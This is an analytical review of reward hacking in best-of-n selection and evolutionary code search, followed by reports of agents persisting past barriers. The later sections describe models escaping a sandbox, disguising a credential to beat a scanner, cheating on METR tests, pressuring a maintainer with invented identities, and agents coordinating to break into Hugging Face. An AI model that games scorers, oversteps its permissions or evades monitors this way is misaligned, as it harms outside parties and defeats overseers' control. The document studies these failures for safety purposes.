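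### When best-of-n is good enough

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is not the best method in general. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it more favourably, although Block co-wrote both papers. They evaluate the selected answer by its *win rate*, the chance that its true reward is higher than that of a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks a random pair of answers wrongly.

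They argue that this is closer to practice, since developers train reward models on pairs and usually compare chatbots by win rate. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the ranking, so the same answer still wins. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that can only draw samples and score them, up to a logarithmic factor. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find that a tuned best-of-n does well.

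Sriraman and Block's limit on the shortfall in win rate includes a term that grows as n times the scorer's pairwise error, and they do not claim that a large n is safe. In the example of the one-in-a-thousand exploit, a scorer that makes no other mistakes misranks only the pairs that contain one exploit and one honest answer, about 0.2% of all pairs. A developer would probably be pleased with a scorer that is right 99.8% of the time. But at n = 1,000, n times the error is 2, and since a win rate cannot be higher than 1, the limit no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee under Huang and colleagues' measure disappears at about the same n.

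Win rate counts a winner that is slightly worse than an ordinary answer and a winner that wipes a customer's records as one loss each. Average true reward also reflects how bad the loss was, if the reward scale can represent it. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a good average reward. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat replies, where one bad answer does little harm, but average true reward, which Huang and colleagues use, is better for a search whose exploits could do lasting harm. The optimality result offers little assurance about such a search.

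Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block assume we know how large the scorer's error is on ordinary answers, and ask how bad the winner could be in the worst case. Khalaf and colleagues instead assume we can measure true reward all the way up to the highest scores, and ask where its average peaks. These measurements give a more useful answer, but they are much harder to obtain for the rare answers that win large searches.

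### Trading score for safety

All three papers propose selection methods that do not always return the highest-scoring candidate. Each method limits the factor by which the search can increase the probability of any single answer, and in best-of-n that limit is n.

Sriraman and Block's method is the simplest. The engineer chooses a second number, *M*, and the software returns a random candidate from the top n/*M*. With n = 10,000 and *M* = 100, that means the top 100. If one sample in a thousand is an exploit, about ten of those 100 are exploits, so an exploit wins about 10% of the time. Under ordinary best-of-n with the same 10,000 samples, an exploit is almost certain to win. However, when the winner is not an exploit, its true value averages about 2.7 instead of 3.9. Drawing more samples no longer adds to the risk, since *M* sets the strength of selection and n only makes the selection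 more precise.

*Soft best-of-n*, which Khalaf and colleagues study, gives every candidate some chance of winning. The chance is proportional to e^(*λ* × score), so a high *λ* behaves like ordinary best-of-n and a *λ* of zero picks at random. When scores are percentile ranks, the sample is large and *λ* is well above 1, the method makes no answer more than about *λ* times as likely as it would be in a single sample. With *λ* = 10, the one-in-a-thousand exploit wins about 1% of the time. Raw scores can remove this limit, because an exploit that scores far above all the other candidates will win nearly every time. In an artificial test where the scorer was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, a well-chosen *λ* gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 samples.

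Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, treats high scores on unlikely answers as suspect. It calculates a cutoff from the n scores and rejects candidates below it. It then goes through the others and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its distance above the cutoff. A setting called *β* controls how cautious the method is. With rewards between 0 and 1, the method can make an answer up to roughly 1/*β* times as likely as the base model does, so a larger *β* keeps the search closer to the base model.

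On GSM8K with OASST as the scorer, InferenceTimePessimism left Phi-3-Mini's accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary best-of-n lowered it. With ArmoRM, best-of-n did slightly better than InferenceTimePessimism, but within the margin of error. However, Huang and colleagues used the best *β* for their method and a fixed 8,192 samples for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block report that when both methods had their best settings, best-of-n mostly matched or beat InferenceTimePessimism in practice. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their own method when the goal is win rate.

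Each method requires choosing another number instead of n, and the right choice depends on the scorer's errors. To set *β*, an engineer needs *ε* and *C*, and Huang and colleagues accept that both may be unknown. HedgeTune can find *λ*, but only from true rewards. *M* has to be small enough that the top n/*M* candidates are not all exploits. With *M* = 100, one exploit in a thousand samples is tolerable, but if one in 50 is an exploit, exploits fill the whole top group and the method always picks one. The engineer can learn which case applies by having people examine many of the highest-scoring candidates, which requires keeping the runners-up that ordinary best-of-n discards.

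## Evolutionary code search and the spread of exploits

An evolutionary search, unlike best-of-n sampling, puts its stored programs into later prompts, so an exploit affects both what the model writes next and which program the engineer receives.

### One generation

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes in detail one round of such a search using OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

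The software maintains several *islands*, separate populations that evolve in parallel, and within each island it favours recent or high-scoring programs as parents. The prompt contains the parent and three to five other stored programs, and the model returns an edit in about 30 seconds.

The software scores new programs in stages to save computing time. It checks that a program is valid code, runs it on a small part of the benchmark, and gives it a longer test only if it scores at least 45 points out of 100. In the longest run, about 12% of new programs passed every stage. An island stores these in a grid, sorted by code length and by how unusual the code is. A new program enters if its cell is empty or if it outscores the program already there. Occasionally, the software copies some programs to a neighbouring island.

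An exploit can spread at every step. Its high score makes it a likely parent. When the software chooses a different parent, the exploit may still appear in the prompt as one of the other programs, and the model can copy the trick from there. Long and short programs don't compete with each other in the grid, but an exploit that outscores everything replaces the program in any cell it reaches, and an edit that only makes it longer can move it into a new cell. Copying between islands spreads it to the rest of the population. Preventing this requires keeping the exploit out of the archive, for example with a check in the scorer or a second agent that screens programs for exploits.

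### From one exploit to many

A simplified search shows how fast an exploit can spread. Suppose a population has 40 programs, and one is an exploit that outscores all the honest ones. To make each new program, the software draws two programs at random, takes the one with the higher score as the parent, and asks the model for an edit. Nine edits in ten leave the exploit working, and honest parents never produce a new one. After 40 edits, the new programs replace the old ones. If exploits make up a share *x* of one generation, their average share of the next is about

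0.9 × (1 − (1 − *x*)²).

| Generation | Exploits among 40 programs | Chance that the next parent is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 9 | 40% |
| 6 | 21 | 78% |
| 8 | 33 | 97% |
| 10 | 35 | 99% |

The number of exploits grows by a factor of nearly 1.8 per generation at first, then levels off because one edit in ten breaks the exploit. Ten generations take 400 edits. If a model instead wrote 400 independent programs, each with a one in a thousand chance of being an exploit, the batch would contain 0.4 exploits on average.

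In this model, a lone exploit leaves no copies in the next generation about 16% of the time by chance, unless the software always keeps its best program. Dividing the population into islands also slows the spread.

One exploit with the top score is enough to win in either kind of search, whether or not it spreads. Once exploits supply most of the parents, though, honest programs receive few edits, so the best honest program left when somebody discovers the exploit is probably worse than it could have been. Picking at random from the top group, as Sriraman and Block suggest for independent samples, offers little protection when copies of the exploit fill that group.

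### What 600 runs contained

In their second paper, Oved and colleagues measured this in practice by analysing the logs of 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). On each task, each strategy had 40 runs of 200 rounds, or 8,000 candidates. For comparison, they also drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

Three of the five tasks came from computer systems: the database scheduler; Cloudcast, which plans how to copy data between clouds cheaply; and PRISM, which schedules requests to language models. The other two were mathematical. Circle packing involves arranging circles in a square, and the Heilbronn problem involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

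On the scheduling task, exploits took over much as the simple model predicts. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. In three runs, exploits filled the entire upper part of the archive. This left no good program without an exploit to use instead, so the researchers excluded those runs from the corrected comparison.

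They also checked what each task's scorer would accept, and how often a run's best program turned out to be invalid.

| Task | Invalid result that the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
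| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | None | 0 of 120 |

PRISM's 18% rate shows that exploits can be more common than they were on the scheduling task. They did not distort the PRISM results, because the logs recorded how many requests each program served and the researchers rejected any program that served too few. Without that check, all three strategies would have returned an exploit.

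The price exploit on Cloudcast was harder to catch. The scorer calculated the cost of a plan from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could submit a network with cheaper connections than the real one. Such a plan still delivered all its data, so it passed the coverage check, and running it again produced the same false price. The researchers found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One of these programs had been EvoX's best on the task, and removing it cut EvoX's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

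### Checking only the would-be leaders

To avoid rerunning every stored program, Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and kept track of the best program that had passed the check so far. They reran a later program only if its recorded score was higher than that program's score. This took about six checks per run instead of 200.

Six checks are few enough for a person to do. The system that Gideoni and colleagues tested runs 50 to 80 rounds an hour, so 200 rounds take between two and a half and four hours, which leaves at least 25 minutes per check on average. But in the worst scheduling run, more than a third of the candidates outscored every honest program, so this rule would require about 70 checks.

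Engineers could avoid that pile-up by applying the rule during the search, so that a candidate that failed would never become a parent and would leave no copies to check. The rule would still miss an exploit that scored below the current leader, and such a program can also become a parent.

### The price of a candidate

Earlier comparisons between evolution and sampling usually gave each method the same number of candidates. But an evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens to produce, depending on the task and strategy, while an independent sample took between 4,100 and 6,000. On average, an evolved program took 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample. The gap widens as a run proceeds, because the earlier programs in the prompt get longer.

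After the researchers removed the exploits and gave both methods the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%.

Comparing methods at equal token counts did not correct AdaEvolve's false lead on the scheduling task. The lead stayed at a factor of 5.06 because the search had found its exploit early, with few tokens, and it fell to 1.02 only after the audit. A limit on the search's budget would probably not have prevented the exploit either.

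### A missing check on length

In the cache-eviction study, a legitimate program scores each token of the prompt, reorders the tokens so that the best *k* come last, and returns only those. In two of four runs, the model's edits removed the five characters of code that cut the list down to *k*, so the resulting programs kept every token.

Since nothing had been discarded, the language model answered almost as well as with its full memory. The two programs scored 95.6, against 95.7 without compression. The researchers found this suspicious and checked which tokens the programs had kept. When they restored the missing characters, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

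The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the top-scoring program did not use the exploit and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the study's best method. By iteration 1,264, a program from a different lineage had replaced it, scoring 95.6. An edit had again removed the cut to *k*, this time from a function outside the markers that showed where the model was allowed to edit.

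Those markers had no effect, because OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them and the code that applied edits didn't check where an edit fell. The search continued for another 236 iterations with the exploit as its leading program. This took between one and three days, since the paper gives a time budget of seven days for such a run in one place and a length of three weeks in another. On either figure an iteration took at least six minutes, so a person had time to read the new leading program before many more followed. The only obvious warning was a score equal to that of a model with no compression.

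The researchers responded by requiring any program that selects individual tokens to return exactly *k* distinct positions within the prompt. The scorer checks this at every stage and treats a violation as invalid output rather than giving it a low score, so a program that keeps every token cannot enter the archive.

Programs that select tokens in blocks cannot always return exactly *k* positions, so the rule for them is looser. The positions must be unique and within the prompt, but the block selector determines how many are returned. As described, this rule would accept a program that returned every position if an edit could also change the selector. The researchers propose a further check for programs that keep the full prompt, which would catch such a program. They also propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which takes about ten lines of code, and adding a sentence to the prompt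 that explains the limit.

### Small edits and full rewrites

*Let the Barbarians In*, a study of ten problems in computer systems research, reports another case of a missing rule. Some language models consist of many smaller networks called experts. The task was to spread copies of these experts over several processors so that the processors had similar loads. One program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one copy.

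The researchers found that the model gamed the scorer more often, and in ways that were harder to spot, when it rewrote the whole file than when it proposed changes to parts of a program. On Cloudcast, for example, the model should have improved only the function that finds a route through the network, but a full rewrite also left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. The researchers advise starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs.

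They argue that small edits make it impossible to change code outside the permitted area. The cache-eviction study shows that this is true only if the software enforces the limit. That study also used small edits with OpenEvolve, and one of them changed the protected function.

*Let the Barbarians In* also suggests limiting how many lines an edit may change, which it compares to penalizing divergence in training. Both methods share a weakness, since a small change can do great damage. Removing five characters would satisfy almost any limit on edit size.

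The two studies differ on what to do with programs that fail. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because some contain good ideas. In one case, a program that timed out at 600 seconds was repaired to run in 2.6 seconds and became the best of its run. The cache-eviction researchers exclude invalid programs altogether. Both can be right, because crashing or running too slowly doesn't raise a program's score, whereas exploiting a flaw in the scoring does. It seems sensible to store crashed programs for repair and to bar rule-breaking ones from becoming parents.

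### Loopholes in mathematics

Mathematical tasks can have the same problem. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system used loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions.

Some exploits came from scorers that checked a general condition only at selected points. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1 but the scorer tests it only at 1,000 evenly spaced values, a function that dips below zero between two of those values still passes. Other exploits came from scoring that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

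In most of these AlphaEvolve experiments that looked for a good construction, each evolved program was itself a search method, with perhaps 100 seconds to find the best mathematical object it could. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects, so there may be far more chances to exploit a gap in the scorer than the number of programs suggests.

Google Cloud gives AlphaEvolve customers several ways to prevent such exploits. They can scan a program's code for forbidden functions, confirm that nothing outside the editable area has changed, and run the program twice to check that the output is the same. Google also advises keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see. If the score combines several measures, the search may improve one and neglect the others, so Google suggests using two or three trial runs to adjust the weight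 of each measure.

The check on code outside the editable area would have caught the exploit at iteration 1,264. But none of these checks verifies that a program did the whole job, so the scheduler that ran 3 of 300 transactions could pass them all, unless it finished fast enough to trigger Google's check for suspiciously short running times.

Google also recommends testing the winner on data the search has not used. This would not expose the scheduler either, because skipping transactions also raises the score on new workloads if the scorer stays the same. New data helps instead with programs that fit the particular tests they have seen.

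### How much progress carries over

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs, each 100 rounds long, cover four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks come from AtCoder programming contests. For each of these, the search could use a public set of tests, while the contest judged entries on a private set.

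The researchers rescored the programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. By their counts, the public and private results both improved in nine cases. In another nine, the public score rose but the private result got worse, and in the remaining 12 the private result did not change.

Six of the nine losses were small, between 1 and 69 points on AtCoder's rating scale, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The paper's text states that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by its counts, three did. The system alone doesn't explain the result. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

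These programs may have overfitted the public tests without breaking any rule, much like the winner's curse in best-of-n sampling. Thirty cases are too few to give a reliable general rate, but they do show that a rising score is weak evidence of progress when the search has seen all the tests.

On the mathematical tasks, the researchers tested how much of the late progress came from adjusting the programs' numerical settings. They took programs from the middle of a run and tuned these settings with a standard method, using 24 test runs per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the full evolutionary run. The evolutionary gains in those cases were real, but tuning could have produced them with less computation and no further rewriting of the code.

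EvoTrace also suggests that a deleted exploit may return. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. The researchers also reran the prompt behind each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, ten more times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but their new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score.

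Pelleriti and colleagues measured this for improvements in general, not for exploits. Still, if an engineer deletes an exploit but keeps the same parent and scorer, the model may well write a similar one. Correcting the scorer before restarting the search is safer.

### Scorers that check the whole result

The two mathematical tasks in the experiments by Oved and colleagues served as a control. A solution to the circle-packing problem is a list of positions and sizes, so a scorer can verify that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap. The Heilbronn scorer rejects any result with a point outside the triangle. The best program passed the check in all 240 runs on these tasks.

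Evolution also had its clearest advantage on one of them, the Heilbronn problem. It still beat sampling by 17 to 26% when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Evolutionary search can therefore produce substantial gains without exploits, at least when the answer is small enough to check completely.

In one case, Georgiev and colleagues went further and used other AI systems to prove that AlphaEvolve's result was correct. AlphaEvolve had found a way to construct certain sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think wrote a proof that the construction worked, and AlphaProof turned it into a formal proof that a computer could check. For similar problems in higher dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. They could take as long as they needed because a wrong construction has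 no side effects.

A short check, such as counting the transactions or the tokens returned, would also have caught most of the exploits in the systems tasks, but it was hard to know which check to write before the search began. An engineer who isn't sure that the scorer is complete could instead sample candidates independently, so that if the top candidate is an exploit, the runners-up are not descended from it.

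Sampling has to draw about six times as many candidates as an evolutionary search to use the same number of tokens, and by the formula for rare exploits, each draw adds to the chance that an exploit wins. Sampling may also give up more performance than the first comparison suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Oved and colleagues found that evolution's advantage averaged 30% on the three systems tasks when both methods used the same number of tokens, and was between 53 and 59% on Cloudcast.

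## Agents that keep retrying

An agent's transcript records what it tried and what came back, and the model reads it before each new step. The transcript is the counterpart of the archive in an evolutionary search. Some of the failures it records come from barriers that people set up on purpose, such as a missing permission or a closed network connection.

### A blocked action as information

Suppose the agent that is speeding up the database scheduler tries to change a file outside its own folder, and the operating system refuses. The error message names the file and the missing permission. The agent reads the message and tries another way to make the same change. If the second attempt fails with a different error, the agent can infer that it got past the first check. The engineer sees two blocked actions in the log, so the barrier seems to be working, but each failure has also given the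 agent information about how the barrier works.

Take a barrier that stops 98% of attempts. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

If each failure raises the next attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, the chance rises from 2% on the first attempt to 4% on the second and 40% on the twentieth. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.98 × 0.96 × … × 0.60, or 0.7%, so the agent succeeds about 99% of the time.

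| Attempts | Chance stays at 2% | Chance rises by half a point per failure | Chance rises by two points per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 69% |
| 20 | 33% | 76% | 99% |

The size of the increase is an assumption, but even half a point per failure more than doubles the final figure.

The more an agent learns from each failure, the faster its chance of getting past a barrier rises. Suppose exactly one of 50 possible routes works, and the agent only crosses off the routes it has tried. After 20 attempts its chance of having succeeded is 40%, not much above the 33% it would have if it picked a route at random each time. For the chance to rise faster, the error messages must reveal what the barrier checks. Less detailed messages would help prevent this, but the agent needs the same messages for ordinary debugging.

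Erasing the transcript also helps. Under the two-point rule, four sessions of five attempts, each starting from an empty transcript, produce at least one success 71% of the time. Erasing the transcript after every one of the twenty attempts brings the figure back to 33%.

Unlike best-of-n sampling, retrying gives an overseer some warning. Under the two-point rule, the agent needs eight attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding, so several blocked actions usually come before a success.

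Pan and colleagues described an early form of this feedback in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. In one of their examples, a model used its earlier social media posts as a guide and rewrote them to gain engagement, and the posts became more toxic. That work is mostly of historical interest, since agents in 2026 run for hours or days and meet real barriers.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

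OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one test, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to block outside access. It took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results. Earlier models had found no way out and gave up on publishing.

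OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but a leaked customer list would have been just as hard to take back. The search lasted long enough that a person watching the session could have stopped it.

In the second incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the system that evaluated the answers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and said, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

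Each step could look acceptable by itself, and only the sequence showed what the model was doing. A check that evaluates one action at a time doesn't consider whether the action serves the same purpose as one it just blocked. OpenAI paused the model, added a monitor that reviews whole runs, and then restored limited access.

Both incidents happened inside a company that was using the model for its own work, so they are more realistic than a laboratory puzzle. But OpenAI chose which cases to describe and did not say how many sessions they came from. The incidents therefore show that such behaviour can happen, but give little indication of how often it does.

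### Forgetting an instruction or overriding it

OpenAI's partial explanation is that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training for that skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI reports no figures for either finding.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that the model had forgotten it was supposed to stay in its sandbox. He thinks its goal overrode its instructions, a problem that better memory would not fix. He also argues that if a system lets a capable agent keep trying without consequences and see what gets flagged, the agent will eventually learn how to avoid being flagged. The second incident supports him, because the model explained how it was getting past a scanner and so had not forgotten the scanner was there. The first is less clear, because the model had two conflicting instructions about where to publish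 and might have lost track of the one from OpenAI. But it almost certainly knew about the sandbox, since it spent an hour trying to leave it.

Researchers have measured the slower kind of failure, *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually stops following its original objective. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest version, an agent had to pursue profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 rounds, then return to its main goal of reducing emissions despite emails and news articles urging it to stay with profit. The longest runs passed 100,000 tokens.

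The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, with separate scores for actions, such as buying the wrong stocks, and inaction, such as failing to sell the old ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0 for actions in all 240 runs that required a change of goal. But it scored 0.72 for inaction in the hardest setting, where it bought the right stocks and kept most of the wrong ones. The paper's description of its adherence as nearly perfect is therefore generous. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

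Length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, although most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues suggest that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. If they are right, a long record of attempts to get round a barrier may make the next attempt more likely, even if the agent learns nothing about the barrier.

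Newer models keep to their assigned goal better, but they can pick up drift from another model's transcript. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the investment test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any recent model. When they had those models continue the transcript of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several adopted the drift. Across all the investment-fund versions of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room with simpler choices, most models recovered. A developer who lets one agent take over another's unfinished work should therefore check the transcript first.

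Drift also does not always keep growing. In the conversations that *Drift No More?* (2025) examines, it levelled off after a number of turns, and reminders of the goal lowered that level.

These experiments provide little evidence about how agents break through barriers, because nothing stopped an agent from buying either kind of stock at any time. The agent also had to choose between two opposed goals under constant pressure towards one of them, which is rare in an ordinary coding task. The findings that carry over are that an instruction given at the start can lose its influence, and that an overseer may first notice this in what the agent fails to undo.

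### Cheating on long tasks

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into persistence while measuring the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time, not how long the agent keeps running.

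Sol cheated on the tests, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Sol's result depends almost entirely on how one treats the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
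|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the cheating affected the tasks that matter for long unattended runs.

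Sol's use of intermediate submissions closely fits the retry model. In some tasks, Sol could submit intermediate versions before its final answer. These submissions were meant to give it feedback on its work, but it used them to extract information about the hidden tests. The DeepSeek model in *AgenticEvolve* similarly used error messages to run extra experiments.

METR's tests are closer to real software work than the investment game is, but unlike most office tasks, they have hidden answers worth finding. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. The results are good evidence that Sol would exploit a scorer when it could, but weak evidence about how it behaves on tasks with nothing like a scorer. METR was testing capability, not alignment. Its agreement required OpenAI to approve the post before publication, though METR states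 that this review did not change its conclusions.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

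Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Each objection from a person gave the agent something to adapt to, as an error message would. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

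An agent also left public instructions and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Separate sessions give less protection when this happens, because erasing a transcript brings the odds back down only if the next agent can't read what the last one left elsewhere.

AISI lists the agent's persistence among the causes, but it also blames its own set-up. It had opened internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agent to leave outside parties alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This cannot explain every case, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It is unclear how far the agents believed that the people they contacted were real.

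Ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do this, because ordinary users get the filters and few of them assign a near-impossible hacking task. But unlike the investment game and METR's tests, these runs show what happened when a persistent agent could reach real targets in the outside world.

### Training an agent to stop

Developers train models to keep going, so they may also be able to train them to stop at a barrier. The most detailed evidence for this is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Sol with Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's training included penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions.

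| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two tests begin just after the model hits a barrier, so they measure retrying directly. In nearly all of its failures with the automated reviewer, Sol sent a similar command again, although the refusal included an instruction not to. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have practised them. OpenAI designed the hacking test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and did not build training tasks to match it. Astra's improvement on all three tests suggests that it learned something more general than a list of forbidden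 actions. It also solved 1.3% of the hacking tasks legitimately, so it had not stopped trying altogether.

A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In the hacking test, Sol's reasoning included discussion of the planted system as a possible trap, while Astra's was mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible, so recognizing the trap doesn't obviously explain Astra's better result. However, Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found so much awareness of testing that it did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

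The fall from 73 flags to 34 is harder to interpret than the other results. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that simulation by judging the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the fall may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. METR had warned in June, before Astra's release, that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. This problem affects tests that record what the model did, such as whether it attacked the off-limits system, less.

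Astra still sometimes does what its training was meant to prevent. In one simulated task, a user asked it to add fake accounts to a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it used administrator access to write the accounts directly into the database without asking. AISI also tested Astra on hard hacking challenges in a fully simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The clearer instruction evidently helped, but OpenAI's summary of the test gives no figure for Sol, so it doesn't show whether training also helped.

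The evidence indicates that further training can reduce this kind of persistence, at least against barriers that the model can recognize. Whether the reduction is large enough depends on how many barriers an agent meets. An agent that works around 19% of warnings has an 88% chance of working around at least one of ten, if each encounter is independent. OpenAI used mostly low-stakes situations and switched off its other safeguards, so the rate in normal use should be lower. But long sessions contain many more encounters, and once an agent has started looking for a way around a barrier, its chance of success can rise with every failure.

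## How long correction took in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts, and outside investigators read the agents' records, so the delay at each step can be measured fairly well. Hugging Face shut the agents out about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from its servers. OpenAI, which was running the test, took eight and a half days to begin shutting it down.

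### What the agents were after

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known weakness and must build a working attack on that weakness. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found they could leave each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began using it as a message board. Three researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, with over 70,000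 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Less than an hour after the main board was created, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent the next several days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

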